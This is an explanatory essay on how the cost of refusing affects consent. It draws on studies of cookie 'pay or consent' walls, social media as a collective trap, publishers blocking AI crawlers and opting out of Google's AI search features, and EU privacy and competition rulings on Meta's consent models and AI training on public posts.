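Refusing tracking on an ordinary cookie banner takes a few seconds. In May 2018 the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* began to charge for refusal. Visitors could accept tracking, pay to avoid it or leave. News publishers set the terms here, although they were the weaker side in their disputes with Google.

*Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) examined the 50 most visited publishers in each of 21 European countries in November 2022 and found 26 with these "pay or consent" walls, including *Der Spiegel* in Germany and *Le Monde* in France. The cheapest way to refuse cost between €0.41 and €11.74 a month before tax. A separate survey of walls, *Legitimate Interest is the New Consent* (2023), found an average price of €3.34, with two thirds of sites charging between €2 and €4.

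Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues also obtained 17 months of browsing records from one of Germany's ten largest national news sites, which charged about €4.25 a month. On the last day, 99.06% of the users who had made a choice had accepted tracking, and 0.94% had paid. The payers read more, so they accounted for 2.2% of page views.

Those percentages leave out anyone who saw the wall and left. To see whether many people did, the study compared traffic at seven German news publishers in the six weeks before and after each put up its wall. The simplest estimate is a fall of less than 1%, with a margin of error of 4 or 5 points either way, which allows for a small loss of readers but rules out a mass departure.

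When refusal is free and takes one click, about 70% to 80% of European users accept, according to the research and industry figures that Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues cite. Among 100 such readers, 80 might accept and 20 refuse. If the publisher then makes readers accept or pay, and nobody leaves, 99 accept and one pays. Nineteen of the 20 who refused now accept, although their opinion of tracking may not have changed.

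The wall also makes each "yes" less informative. Under the free banner, only the 80 readers who preferred tracking to a free refusal clicked "accept". Under the wall, a publisher that picks one of the 99 acceptors at random has an 81% chance of finding such a reader. Picking from all 100 readers would give it an 80% chance, so a click on "accept" is almost no evidence that a reader prefers tracking to a free refusal.

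### What the price pays for

A publisher can defend the wall by saying that journalism costs money and that readers may either pay or share their data. On this view, someone who refuses both is asking to read for free. A price equal to the advertising income the publisher loses would fit this defence well.

The measured prices are much higher. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues estimate that a large German publisher earns an average of €0.24 a month in advertising from a user it can track. Walls that removed advertising for payers charged an average of €3.24 a month, more than 13 times as much. The advertising estimate is limited because it uses two publishers' sales between 2014 and 2016 and counts browsers, so one reader with a phone and a laptop appears twice. People who pay also read more than average, so they would have seen more advertisements. But payers at the German news site viewed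 only about two and a half times as many pages a day as other users, far too few to explain the gap.

By the study's calculation, a publisher with a million users would earn €232,000 a month with a free "reject" button and €270,000 with a wall, or 16.4% more. Most of the gain, €30,400, comes from the 10,000 users who pay. The 190,000 who switch from refusing to accepting add only about 4 cents each, or €7,600 in total. On these assumptions, a publisher could let everyone else refuse for free and lose only a fifth of the gain if the same 10,000 people still paid, though they might not if they could also refuse for free.

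Paying doesn't always stop all data collection either. In the 2022 sample, people who paid encountered 87% fewer third-party trackers on average, but only one of the 26 publishers removed them all. *Legitimate Interest is the New Consent* found 14 websites that still collected some data from subscribers by default, on a legal ground other than consent. *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023) found no meaningful link between a site's price and the number of tracking cookies it set for people who accepted tracking. It also found that people who had already accepted could not easily switch to paying.

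### What people say about the walls

*I will never pay for this* (2025) describes focus groups in which several participants said they wouldn't pay under any circumstances. They resented the walls and expected to be able to reject cookies without losing anything. Some would consider a low price, and exclusive content made people more willing both to pay and to accept tracking. Focus groups can reveal people's reasons, but not how common each reason is.

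*Are we ready to pay for online services without targeted advertising?*, from France's data protection authority, CNIL, reports a Harris Interactive survey which found that 56% of French people pay for video on demand, at an average of €20 a month. Respondents were less keen on subscriptions as an alternative to targeted advertising, though this varied a lot between services. Many people who can afford €3 a month would apparently rather not spend it to avoid targeted advertising.

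The privacy campaign group noyb argues that the walls make free consent impossible. Its *Pay or Okay Report* (2025) calculates that in France, refusing on a single website costs a user about eight times what the whole digital advertising industry earns from that user. The report's announcement contrasts consent rates of 99% to 99.9% with studies in which only 0.16% to 7% of people want tracking or personalised advertising.

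The high figures agree with Müller-Tribbensee's, but the low ones are misleading. The 0.16% matches Utz and colleagues' result for people who had to tick every box, which is a poor measure of what people want. In the same experiment, most people who chose between two equal buttons accepted. A fairer comparison is between the 99% who accept at the walls and the 60% to 80% who accept when refusing is free and easy. Even by that comparison, a large group accepts only because of the price.

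It is harder to say how strongly these people object. A reader who would pay 50 cents to avoid tracking accepts it when the price is €4, and so does one who thinks nobody should have to pay for privacy. But traffic hardly changed, and if many readers hated tracking, some of them would probably have left. Most of those who changed their answer may have had a mild preference, worth less to them than a few euros or a favourite newspaper. When European authorities judge whether such consent is freely given, they mostly look at whether the price is reasonable.

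### If everyone left

A reader can escape a newspaper's tracking by paying or leaving, regardless of what other readers do, but what a person loses by leaving a social network depends on who else stays. The publishers' dilemma had the same structure, but its numbers were invented. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured a similar dilemma among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023).

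The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked about deactivating together with students across the university. The students knew that their answers could affect what they were paid and whether they had to deactivate, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have all students, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

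Both answers can be true. If a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a month in which everyone uses it is worth −$28 to her, because she would pay $28 to have nobody use it. A month in which she alone leaves is worth −$87, because leaving alone would make her another $59 worse off.

| | Value to the average TikTok user |
|---|---:|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
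| Everyone uses it, including her | −$28 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$87 |

She can choose only between the second row and the third, and she sensibly stays on TikTok. The $59 a month measures how much better it is for her to be on TikTok than to be the one person left out. It can't show whether she is glad that TikTok exists, because being left out is so unpleasant only because TikTok exists. An economist who asked only the first question would mistakenly conclude that TikTok makes her $59 a month better off.

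About 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. A company that looked only at who had an account couldn't tell these users from the others. In the version published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues again found that the platforms benefit students on the standard measure but harm them once the effects on non-users are included.

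These results may not hold for older people, who may depend less on social media than students do. It is also easier to wish for a month without TikTok than for a permanent end to it, and some students may have given the answer that sounded more virtuous. The results also do not show that students' agreement to TikTok's terms fails Dougherty's test, since much of the loss from leaving comes from friends who keep using the app.

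But the experiment does put a rough price on exclusion for an individual. Suppose a social network lets people keep an account only if they allow AI training on their posts. A student who needs $59 to give up her account for a month will accept the training if keeping her posts out of the model is worth less than that to her. She might value it at $40 a month, for example, and still click "I agree".

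### From a few seconds to a livelihood

The costs of refusing vary widely across these studies. In Farronato's experiment, an extra click added about 4 seconds to the 7.34 seconds that people spent on a neutral banner. The study values time at the average American wage of $36 an hour, which makes those 4 seconds worth about 4 cents. Refusing at a cookie wall costs a few euros a month, and leaving TikTok while others stay costs the average student $59. The publisher in the CMA's evidence stood to lose millions of pounds a year. No experiment tests a cost near that size, and researchers could not realistically remove newspapers from Google at random to see which of them then consented.

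If a delay worth 4 cents stops most refusals, a threat to someone's livelihood would presumably stop nearly all of them, but people would accept for different reasons. People miss a hidden button because they are in a hurry and don't look for it. An editor who might lose a third of the newspaper's readers does look, takes legal advice and makes a decision. Cookie experiments are therefore good evidence that people often agree without knowing what they have agreed to, but they can't show whether a deliberate "yes" counts as consent when the person saying it has a great deal to lose.

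The stakes also differ. Tracking by one more website does most people little visible harm, and they can delete the cookies later. An illustrator who allows AI training on her portfolio may be helping to build a product that competes with her, and she can't undo the training. She is likely to care more about her answer than someone responding to a cookie banner, so the share of people who don't mind cookies can't be used to estimate the share of illustrators who don't mind training.

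The experiments show that a high acceptance rate is not enough to infer that people are generally willing. A pre-ticked box, a missing reject button or a charge of €4 can raise the rate without changing anyone's opinion. When people would lose their income by refusing, almost everybody will accept, whether 10% or 90% of them are willing. A company could learn more by reducing what people lose by refusing and then counting how many leave. Google's August 2026 switch comes close to doing this for publishers.

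## Measuring AI opt-outs in use: blocked crawlers and Google's AI search control

News publishers could refuse some AI uses years before Google introduced its AI search control. From August 2023, they could block GPTBot, the crawler that collects OpenAI's training data, in their robots.txt files. In late September of that year, Google gave them a similar choice over Gemini through another robots.txt entry, Google-Extended. Neither entry changes a site's place in Google Search, so publishers that objected to training could refuse it with almost no downside, and many of the largest did.

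### Who blocks AI crawlers

In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2026) followed 30 large news sites. Most are American, ranging from *The New York Times* to ESPN and the celebrity site TMZ, and a few are British, such as the BBC and the *Guardian*. About three quarters blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, beginning in mid-2023. Fewer than 60% of the 500 largest news sites blocked AI crawlers, and fewer than 10% of the top retailers did. Retailers earn their money from sales, so they lose less if a chatbot describes their products first.

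Blocking is also uncommon across the wider web. Liu examined the robots.txt files of 202,335 sites that ranked in Google's top ten for at least one search. Before the switch opened to everyone in August 2026, 11% blocked at least one AI crawler. Even among the sites that Liu classifies as publishers or news, only about one in eight did.

A block isn't always a considered decision. Nearly two thirds of the sites that block Google-Extended use a ready-made robots.txt file from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. The file disallows a list of AI crawlers, and site owners can turn it on with one click. The owners of the other 5,400 or so sites, including nearly all the large ones, wrote the rule themselves. An entry in a national newspaper's file is therefore better evidence of what the owner wants than the same entry on a small blog.

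Some crawlers ignore these entries. The technical standard for robots.txt states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization". Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhao and Berman, found that crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter and that some AI-related crawlers rarely checked the file. A publisher that has clearly refused may therefore still have its articles copied.

### Did blocking cost publishers readers?

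Zhao and Berman also measured how traffic changed after a site first blocked an AI crawler. They adapted the difference-in-differences method from the Spanish studies to sites that act at different times. Suppose one newspaper blocks in August 2023, another in October and a third never does. In September, researchers can use traffic at the other two to estimate how the first newspaper's traffic might have moved without a block. By November, they can use only the third for comparison.

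Visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. The estimate was similar in three datasets, including a panel from the research firm Comscore that records what American households browse on their computers. Household data helps because blocked crawlers may also stop visiting, which could look like a loss of readers. But the panel estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. Another method using the same panel found a fall of only about 2%.

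An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, reported much larger losses of 23% of total traffic and 14% of human traffic. The current version counts only the first six weeks after a block, and stops before May 2024 so that the launch of AI Overviews can't distort the result. The narrower period probably explains much of the change. It makes the comparison cleaner, but the estimate still shrank by two thirds between versions, so it should be treated with caution.

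Zhao and Berman's checks make it less likely that the smaller fall was a coincidence rather than an effect of blocking. The blockers' traffic had not been falling relative to other sites beforehand, and a recent drop in traffic did not make a site more likely to block. When the researchers replaced the real blocking dates with random ones, none of 50 attempts produced as large a fall. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 changed nothing else in their robots.txt files at the time.

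That leaves only six sites that never blocked, which is a weak basis for comparison when the sample mixes sports, celebrity news and politics. The fall also came oddly fast, because blocking GPTBot affects later models and doesn't remove what an existing chatbot has learned from a newspaper's archive within six weeks. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI products mentioned blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. For this to explain the whole fall, such mentions would have had to prompt about one in fourteen visits to some of the world's biggest news sites, which seems far too many given how few people reached them through AI at the time.

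After about 20 weeks, the fall is no longer distinguishable from zero. Sites ranked 101st to 500th show no fall, although their traffic is harder to measure. So the largest publishers may have lost a few percent of their visits for some months, for reasons still unclear, but there is no good evidence that an ordinary newspaper loses readers by refusing AI training.

Yu-Kai Lin's *Opting Out of Generative AI?* (2026), which Liu cites, finds that news sites fell in traffic rankings after blocking the crawler OpenAI uses for search, but not after blocking the one it uses for training. This makes sense because search answers, unlike training, can link to a publisher.

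### What AI answers do to clicks

Publishers lose clicks to AI answers whether or not they allow Google to use their articles. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign who sees an AI Overview. Liu cites two from 2026, one by Agarwal and Sen and one by Wang and colleagues. In both, an overview cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where it appeared.

PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes the first randomised study, with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. Clicks to publishers fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on sponsored results stayed flat, so the loss fell on publishers rather than on Google's advertising. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives slightly lower figures, apparently for the same experiment, and reports that participants were no more satisfied with their searches.

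Google disagrees about satisfaction. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, its June 2026 post announcing the switch, it says its AI features make people more satisfied with Search and lead them to search more often. If people do search more, a 40% fall in clicks per search overstates the fall in total clicks.

Observational studies tend to find larger effects. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) covered 68,879 different searches by 900 people over a month. They clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. But Google decides which searches get an overview, and it may choose ones where people would have clicked less anyway. The same doubt applies to an Ahrefs finding, quoted by PPC Land, that AI Overviews are associated with a 58% lower click rate for the top result.

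By mid-2026, AI Overviews appeared on 43% of American searches, up from 15% a year earlier, according to Similarweb figures that Liu cites. If a site's Google visitors came evenly from all kinds of searches, a 40% loss of clicks on the searches with AI Overviews would reduce its total Google clicks by about 17%. A site that mostly answers practical questions could lose far more. PPC Land notes that the founder of a Berlin guide for expatriates reported losing 70% of its traffic, though this one report doesn't isolate the effect of AI Overviews.

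Zhao and Berman found that traffic to the 30 news sites they studied fell by about 13% relative to large retail sites after August 2024. Most of the drop was in direct visits rather than visits through Google, so Google did not cause all of the loss.

These studies compare clicks when Google shows AI answers with clicks when it doesn't, but a publisher can decide only whether those answers may use its pages. The next table shows why that is a different question. Each row gives one site's clicks from 1,000 searches. The numbers are invented, but the drop between the first two totals matches the 40% fall in the experiments.

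| | From the ordinary listing | From links in the AI answer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google shows no AI answer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The AI answer links to the site | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| The site opts out alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |

This site has lost 40 clicks because of the AI answer. Opting out doesn't bring them back, because Google writes the answer from other sites' pages. The site also loses another 10 clicks, because only five of the 15 people who used to click its link in the answer now click its ordinary listing instead. The site therefore does best to stay in the AI answer, even though the answer has made it worse off. Similarly, the students would have paid to have TikTok disappear but wanted money to quit it on their own.

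### What Google's control covers

The switch is in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, and a site that opts out loses its links in all of them. According to 9to5Google, it does not cover the separate Gemini app. Google-Extended still controls training, so a publisher that wants to refuse both training and AI answers has to set two controls in different places.

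Google says it does not use the switch to rank ordinary results. It may still use an excluded site's text to run Search in general, for example to help its systems understand the language people use. It also warns that an AI answer may show material from other sites that resembles the excluded site's.

Every site is included by default. As with cookie banners, the company that wants the data also words the choice. On the settings page, Google encourages owners to stay in to maximise their visibility, and tells them that if they opt out they will get no traffic or impressions (showings of a link to a user) from AI features. Both statements are true, but the page doesn't include a figure for how many readers AI answers may be keeping away from their sites.

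The setting applies to a whole domain, a subdomain or a directory. A newspaper can exclude its recipes if they have their own directory, but it can't exclude just one investigation. PPC Land reports that in February 2026 a senior Google executive called letting publishers skip AI Overviews a huge engineering challenge. Google began testing the setting less than four months later, on the day that Britain's CMA ordered it to offer publishers a choice. Google must add controls for individual pages by March 2027.

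### Top Stories inside the AI answer

Google's promise about ordinary results is harder to apply when an ordinary feature appears inside an AI one. Top Stories, the row of headlines Google shows for subjects in the news, existed long before AI Overviews, but in 2026 Google began placing it inside some of them.

Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports figures from NewzDash, which sells news-visibility tracking. When trending news searches showed a Top Stories row, it was inside an AI Overview 15.5% of the time in the United States and 17.46% of the time in Britain. NewzDash did not find a separate Top Stories row on those pages. Its chief executive, John Shehata, thinks publishers that opt out will probably lose their place in the embedded row. Google has not confirmed this, and NewzDash has not published its sample sizes.

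If Shehata is right, a publisher that refuses AI answers also loses headline links on the same page. Losing those links is closer to a penalty in Dougherty's sense than losing links within the AI text, because Google can show headlines without the publisher's agreement to AI use. The loss would mostly affect news publishers, since recipe sites and illustrators' portfolios rarely appear in Top Stories.

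### One site's month outside AI search

Cyrus Shepard runs Zyppy, a small firm that advises websites on how to appear in search results. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) describes opting Zyppy's own site out of Google's AI features for 28 days in September. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about a tenth of its total, and these stopped within an hour. Zyppy still ranked first in the ordinary results for some searches. When he reversed the setting, the AI impressions came back almost as quickly.

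Liu confirmed the change from outside. In the weeks before the test, Google cited Zyppy in 6 of 10 AI Overviews for searches where the site ranked in the top ten. During the test, it cited Zyppy in none of 7.

Estimating the effect on readers took more guesswork, because Google did not yet report clicks from AI features separately. Shepard compared the site's total search clicks with and without the AI links. He estimated that people had clicked on about 0.9% of the AI links they saw, compared with about 0.4% of the site's search links overall. By his calculation, AI features supplied about 21% of the site's search clicks. He added another 2% for what he calls a halo effect, in which people who see a site in the AI answer become more likely to click on its ordinary listing, bringing the total to 23%.

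This is the right kind of test for a publisher that wants to know what it would lose if it alone left. It measures the drop from 60 clicks to 50 in the table. Shepard used total clicks, so his figure already accounts for people who switched to the ordinary link.

But it is based on very few clicks. At a rate of 0.9%, 500 to 1,000 impressions produce 5 to 9 clicks a day, out of perhaps 20 to 40 from all of Google Search. The halo effect amounts to less than one click a day. There was no similar site for comparison, so one popular article or a quiet week could have changed the result considerably.

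Shepard warns that he tested only one site, that others could see much larger or smaller effects, and that he had worked to get his own pages cited in AI answers. He also publishes advice on how to do this, and a large estimate makes that advice look more valuable. Zyppy's readers, who study search results for a living, may be unusually likely to click on a source. A local newspaper shouldn't assume it would lose 23%, but the result gives it reason to doubt that links in AI answers are worthless.

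### Hardly anyone left

Outsiders can't see which sites have used the switch, so Liu inferred it from a pattern like Zyppy's, in which a site keeps its rank in the ordinary results but Google stops citing it in AI Overviews. The study focused on sites that already blocked AI crawlers, since their owners seemed most likely to opt out.

A week after the worldwide launch, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of 14,871 such sites. Liu then followed 423 of the larger ones individually until mid-November, and only Reuters had dropped to zero citations. Google had cited it in half of the relevant AI Overviews in September but in none of 108 in November, while its ordinary listings still had snippets. Reuters hasn't said whether it opted out. In June, the general manager of its digital business said it would evaluate the control, "probably testing as well".

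Some sites that appeared to leave Google's AI overviews were probably cited less because Google changed how it picks sources. In the first week of September, the share of relevant overviews that cited Amazon, which blocks Google-Extended, fell from 60% to 25%. But the shares for eBay and Home Depot fell about as far, and most of the large blockers had recovered by November.

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, and the education company Chegg both sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews, but even they stayed in its AI search. In the autumn of 2026, Google was citing both about as often as before.

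Hardly any sites had used nosnippet either, which opts a page out but also removes its snippet from ordinary results. Only 0.2% of the ordinary listings in Liu's data lacked a snippet, and that share did not change when the switch arrived in September. Almost every site therefore stayed in both before and after it could leave without losing its snippet. If the low share before September had meant that publishers were trapped, many should have left once the switch arrived.

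Liu's method would miss a site that tried leaving briefly between two snapshots of the results, and it would probably miss a newspaper that excluded one small section. The evidence is weaker for the smallest sites because Google cites them only occasionally. Still, if even 5% of the 423 larger sites had left entirely, Liu should have found about 21 of them.

### Waiting for the click data

Several publishers said they were not ready to decide. From June 2026, Google gave some site owners a count of their AI impressions, but not clicks (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). An editor could learn that Google had shown links to the newspaper 50,000 times in AI answers, but not whether 50 or 5,000 people had followed them.

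*Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) collects comments that publishers made to the trade publication Digiday and at its London conference in October. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" because nobody wanted to switch off a large part of their business without knowing what it brought in. He expected the figures just before Black Friday, a bad time for a review site to experiment. The Economist Group hadn't tested the control either and wanted to make more structured decisions based on data. Carly Steven of the *Daily Mail* said it still mattered to be where the users were, a reason for holding off that more data might not change.

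Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, objected that publishers had to opt out of all the AI search features or none. David Buttle, who founded a publishers' coalition on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they keep supplying content voluntarily and do not ask for some other form of payment.

Google had to give British publishers the click data by 3 December. It released the data two days early, to sites worldwide, in an update announced in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). Site owners can now see how many people clicked through from AI features and what share of impressions led to a click. They can also see the broad subjects people asked about, but not individual searches, which Google withholds for privacy reasons.

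*New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". Google adds that, among sites with AI impressions every day, half get a higher click rate from AI features than from Search overall, which means the other half don't. A high click rate also doesn't show that AI answers help a site. In the table above, the new report would record the 15 clicks from the AI answer, but not the 40 that the site lost when the answer appeared.

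*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026), the first independent look at the data, was less favorable. It covered a group of websites, checked on the day of the release. AI features brought a noticeable minority of the sites' search clicks, usually at a lower click rate than the site's overall rate. AI impressions rose on every site between the two periods compared, but the click rate fell on most. For most of the publishers' sites, AI features accounted for much of the visibility in Discover but a far smaller share of the clicks.

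Wilson-Beales says his sites aren't a fair sample of the web, and he doesn't claim that Google's figure is wrong. He also points out that Google hasn't explained whether clicks on a Top Stories row inside an AI Overview count as AI clicks. If they do, the report's count of AI clicks may include readers who were following an ordinary headline.

He advises publishers to add up their AI clicks before opting out, but to treat the total as traffic at risk, not as a forecast of the loss, because some of those readers would use the ordinary link instead. To find out how many, a publisher still has to opt out for a few weeks, as Shepard did, preferably with only one section of its site so that it can compare that section with the others.

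### Why so few left

The simplest explanation is that most site owners are content with AI Overviews, or at least don't mind them. Liu leans partly this way, concluding that the old search penalty "did not bind most of them to begin with". The evidence for the larger sites fits that conclusion. They stayed in even when they could leave without losing their ordinary listing, so the threat of losing it can't have been the only thing keeping them in.

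Publishers that stay in AI Overviews may still dislike the arrangement. Penske sued Google over AI Overviews but stayed in them. In the table, a publisher that would much rather return to 100 clicks still has good reason to prefer 60 to 50. Its choice doesn't show whether it wanted the AI answers to exist or thinks it should be paid for supplying them.

Fear of losing readers better explains the larger publishers' behaviour. Many refused AI training, where they lost little by refusing, but stayed in AI search because leaving meant losing links. Unlike the loss of a snippet under nosnippet, most of this loss isn't something Google added to discourage refusal. Top Stories may be an exception, but how much it matters depends on a detail Google hasn't yet explained.

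Lack of information also helps explain why few sites have opted out, but it is hard to tell how much. Big publishers can move quickly. Liu found that among a group of heavily cited sites that now block GPTBot, about half had done so within 60 days of being able to. If a tenth of the 423 larger sites had wanted to leave AI Overviews and had moved at that speed, about 20 would have left by the end of October. Liu found at most one. But blocking GPTBot had almost no downside, so publishers could decide without traffic figures, whereas using Google's switch put an unknown number of readers at risk.

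Publishers now have those figures, so the next few months will test their explanation for waiting. If large publishers start to leave after the Christmas season, they were probably waiting for the data. If they still stay, Steven's reason looks more important than Dicker's. The controls for individual pages will be another test, since a newspaper may allow its weather reports in AI answers but not its investigations.

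For small sites and individuals, staying in is much weaker evidence of a decision, because they may not know about the setting or have the Search Console account it requires. An illustrator whose portfolio is on another company's platform can't change the setting, because only the site's owner can. She can still leave the platform or stop adding to it. Peukert and colleagues (2024), whose study Liu cites, found that after some photographers' pictures went into an AI training dataset, those photographers left their platform at a higher rate and uploaded less.

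## Privacy law and people's choices about AI training

European privacy law gives people some control over their personal data, no matter who runs the website that holds it. The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including public Facebook comments, chatbot conversations and cookies. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. Consent is the best known, but companies that train AI often rely on another.

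### What counts as consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Consent is specific when a person can agree to one use of her data without agreeing to the rest. To be informed, she must at least know who wants the data and why. She must also show her agreement by a statement or a clear action, so "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" do not count.

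An opt-out therefore can't produce consent in this legal sense, however easy it is to use. Simmons thought board members could agree to move a meeting by staying silent, but a company that needs consent under the GDPR must get each person to actively agree. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this rule to a German lottery website that had ticked its cookie consent box in advance.

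Under the GDPR, even a deliberate "yes" can fail to count as valid consent. Consent isn't free if a person has no genuine choice, or can't refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". Anyone judging whether consent is free must also take "utmost account" of whether people have to agree to a use of their data that the service doesn't need in order to get the service.

Suppose a weather app uses a woman's location to show her the local forecast. The app's maker can use her location for this because the forecast needs it. But if the app won't open unless she also lets the maker train an AI model on her location history, it is doubtful that tapping "I agree" counts as consent, because the forecast would work without the training. She is in a similar position to a patient whose surgeon will operate only if she gives her medical history to a drug company.

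"Utmost account" does not amount to a ban, and the GDPR doesn't say how burdensome refusing may be before it counts as a detriment. The CJEU addressed both points in a case about Facebook.

### What the court required of Facebook

In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Facebook, now Meta, from combining German users' Facebook data with data about their activity on other websites, apps and Meta services unless they consented. Users had been required to accept the combination to open an account. Meta challenged the order in a Düsseldorf court, which referred questions to the CJEU. The CJEU ruled in July 2023 in *Case C-252/21*, usually called Meta v Bundeskartellamt.

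The judges held that users can consent even when a company has a dominant position, meaning enough market power to largely ignore rivals and customers. But dominance is an important factor, because it can limit users' freedom to choose and create a clear imbalance between them and the company. The company has to prove that the consent was free.

Users must also be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need, without giving up the service. Meta therefore had to offer users who refused, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without the extra data use.

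People who refuse tracking on a social network are entitled to an equivalent service, which settles much of the philosophers' argument about baselines, at least for those users. The GDPR doesn't give newspapers the same entitlement, since owning articles doesn't make them personal data.

But the court also said the equivalent service might cost money, and did not say when a fee is necessary or how high it may be. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described this as an apparent endorsement of "pay or okay". In *Meta's peculiar acumen*, Kuenzler likewise interprets the judgment as letting dominant social networks charge people who reject the data use. A person who can't afford the fee may still have to choose between being tracked and going without the service.

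### Paying Meta to refuse

In November 2023 Meta began asking European users to either accept personalised advertising or pay for Facebook and Instagram without ads. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web, about three times the average price that Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues found news publishers charging for ad-free access.

Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, partly answered the question about fees in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024). It concluded that large platforms will not, in most cases, obtain valid consent if they offer only these two choices. It urged them to consider adding a third choice, a free version with advertising that uses less personal data or none, such as an advertisement for running shoes beside a post about a marathon.

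The EDPB told regulators to examine whether the fee pushes people into consenting, whether people can agree to one purpose and refuse another, and what they lose if they neither consent nor pay. It did not set a maximum fee. Losing access to a network can be a detriment when the service plays a decisive part in someone's social or working life. A student whose friends all stay on TikTok would have a good claim of detriment, and a stronger one than a reader who can switch to another newspaper. The opinion covers only large platforms.

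The European Commission reached a similar result under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's rulebook for the largest platforms. The DMA bars designated "gatekeepers" from combining personal data across services without consent as the GDPR defines it, and requires them to offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. In April 2025 the Commission decided that Meta's two choices broke this rule and fined it €200 million. Euronews (2026) puts Meta's 2024 revenue at about €150 billion, so the fine was roughly half a day's revenue.

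The decision covers only the period from March 2024, when the DMA's duties became binding, to November 2024, when Meta changed its model, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*. Meta's change lowered prices and added a free version with "less personalised" advertisements. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission expressly left this version out of its assessment, and that Meta is challenging the decision in court.

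Adding a free choice did not end the dispute, because Meta still designed the screens. BEUC (2026), a European federation of consumer groups, complained that the less personalised option came later in the process than the others and that Meta described it in unclear and non-neutral language. The cookie experiments give reason to take this complaint seriously, because hiding "reject all" on a second page stopped most refusals.

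Meta made minor changes under the threat of further penalties, then promised the Commission more. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that, starting in January 2026, users would choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertisements and sharing less for more limited personalisation. It described this as the first such choice on Meta's social networks. The choice concerns advertising, so a user who picks the less personalised version has not refused AI training.

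### An opt-out that isn't consent

If Meta asked for consent to train AI on people's posts, it would have to meet the same standard. It could not treat users who ignored the request as having consented, and it would have to let those who refused keep an equivalent account. Another legal ground is much more attractive to a company that wants billions of posts.

The usual legal ground is legitimate interests. A company can rely on it if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve that aim, and the interests or rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Those people have a right to object, but the company does not need them to agree first, as it would if it relied on consent.

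| | Consent | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| If she does nothing | The company may not use the data | The company may use the data |
| What the company must show | That she freely agreed | That it needs the data and her interests don't outweigh its own |
| How she says no | She refuses, or withdraws at any time, without giving a reason | She objects on grounds relating to her own situation |
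| Whether the company can overrule her | No | Yes, if it has compelling grounds |

A company may choose to go beyond the requirements in the right-hand column and honour every objection without asking for a reason. That makes the opt-out more useful, but users who don't object still haven't consented. The company's lawyers would be arguing that the balance of interests favours the training, which can be true even if most users dislike it or have never heard of it.

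An easy opt-out still strengthens a company's claim to legitimate interests. Training intrudes less on people who can avoid it with little effort or loss, which helps the company when its interests are weighed against theirs. The burden of refusing therefore also counts under legitimate interests, but as one consideration among several rather than as a condition.

The practical case for this ground is strong. A public comment may mention several people, and an AI company has no easy way to find all of them and get an answer. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't, such as in age or language, and a model trained only on their posts could work badly for everyone else. The objection is that the law seems to reward companies for not asking. If most people ignore a request for consent, the company doesn't have their consent, but if they ignore a notice, the notice may still be enough.

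In its Facebook judgment, the CJEU accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's data use. The case concerned data gathered from across the internet, including what people did away from Facebook. A German court soon had to consider whether public posts alone are different.

### Meta's use of public posts

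Suppose Katrin, who lives in Cologne, complained in a public Facebook comment in 2015 that the council was closing the swimming pool. In June 2024 Meta announced that it would train AI on posts like hers. It paused the plan after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns, then revived it in April 2025. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the data was public Facebook and Instagram content from adults in Europe, and Meta told users about the plan in the app or by email. Meta planned to use the content for its language model, Llama, and its chatbot, Meta AI.

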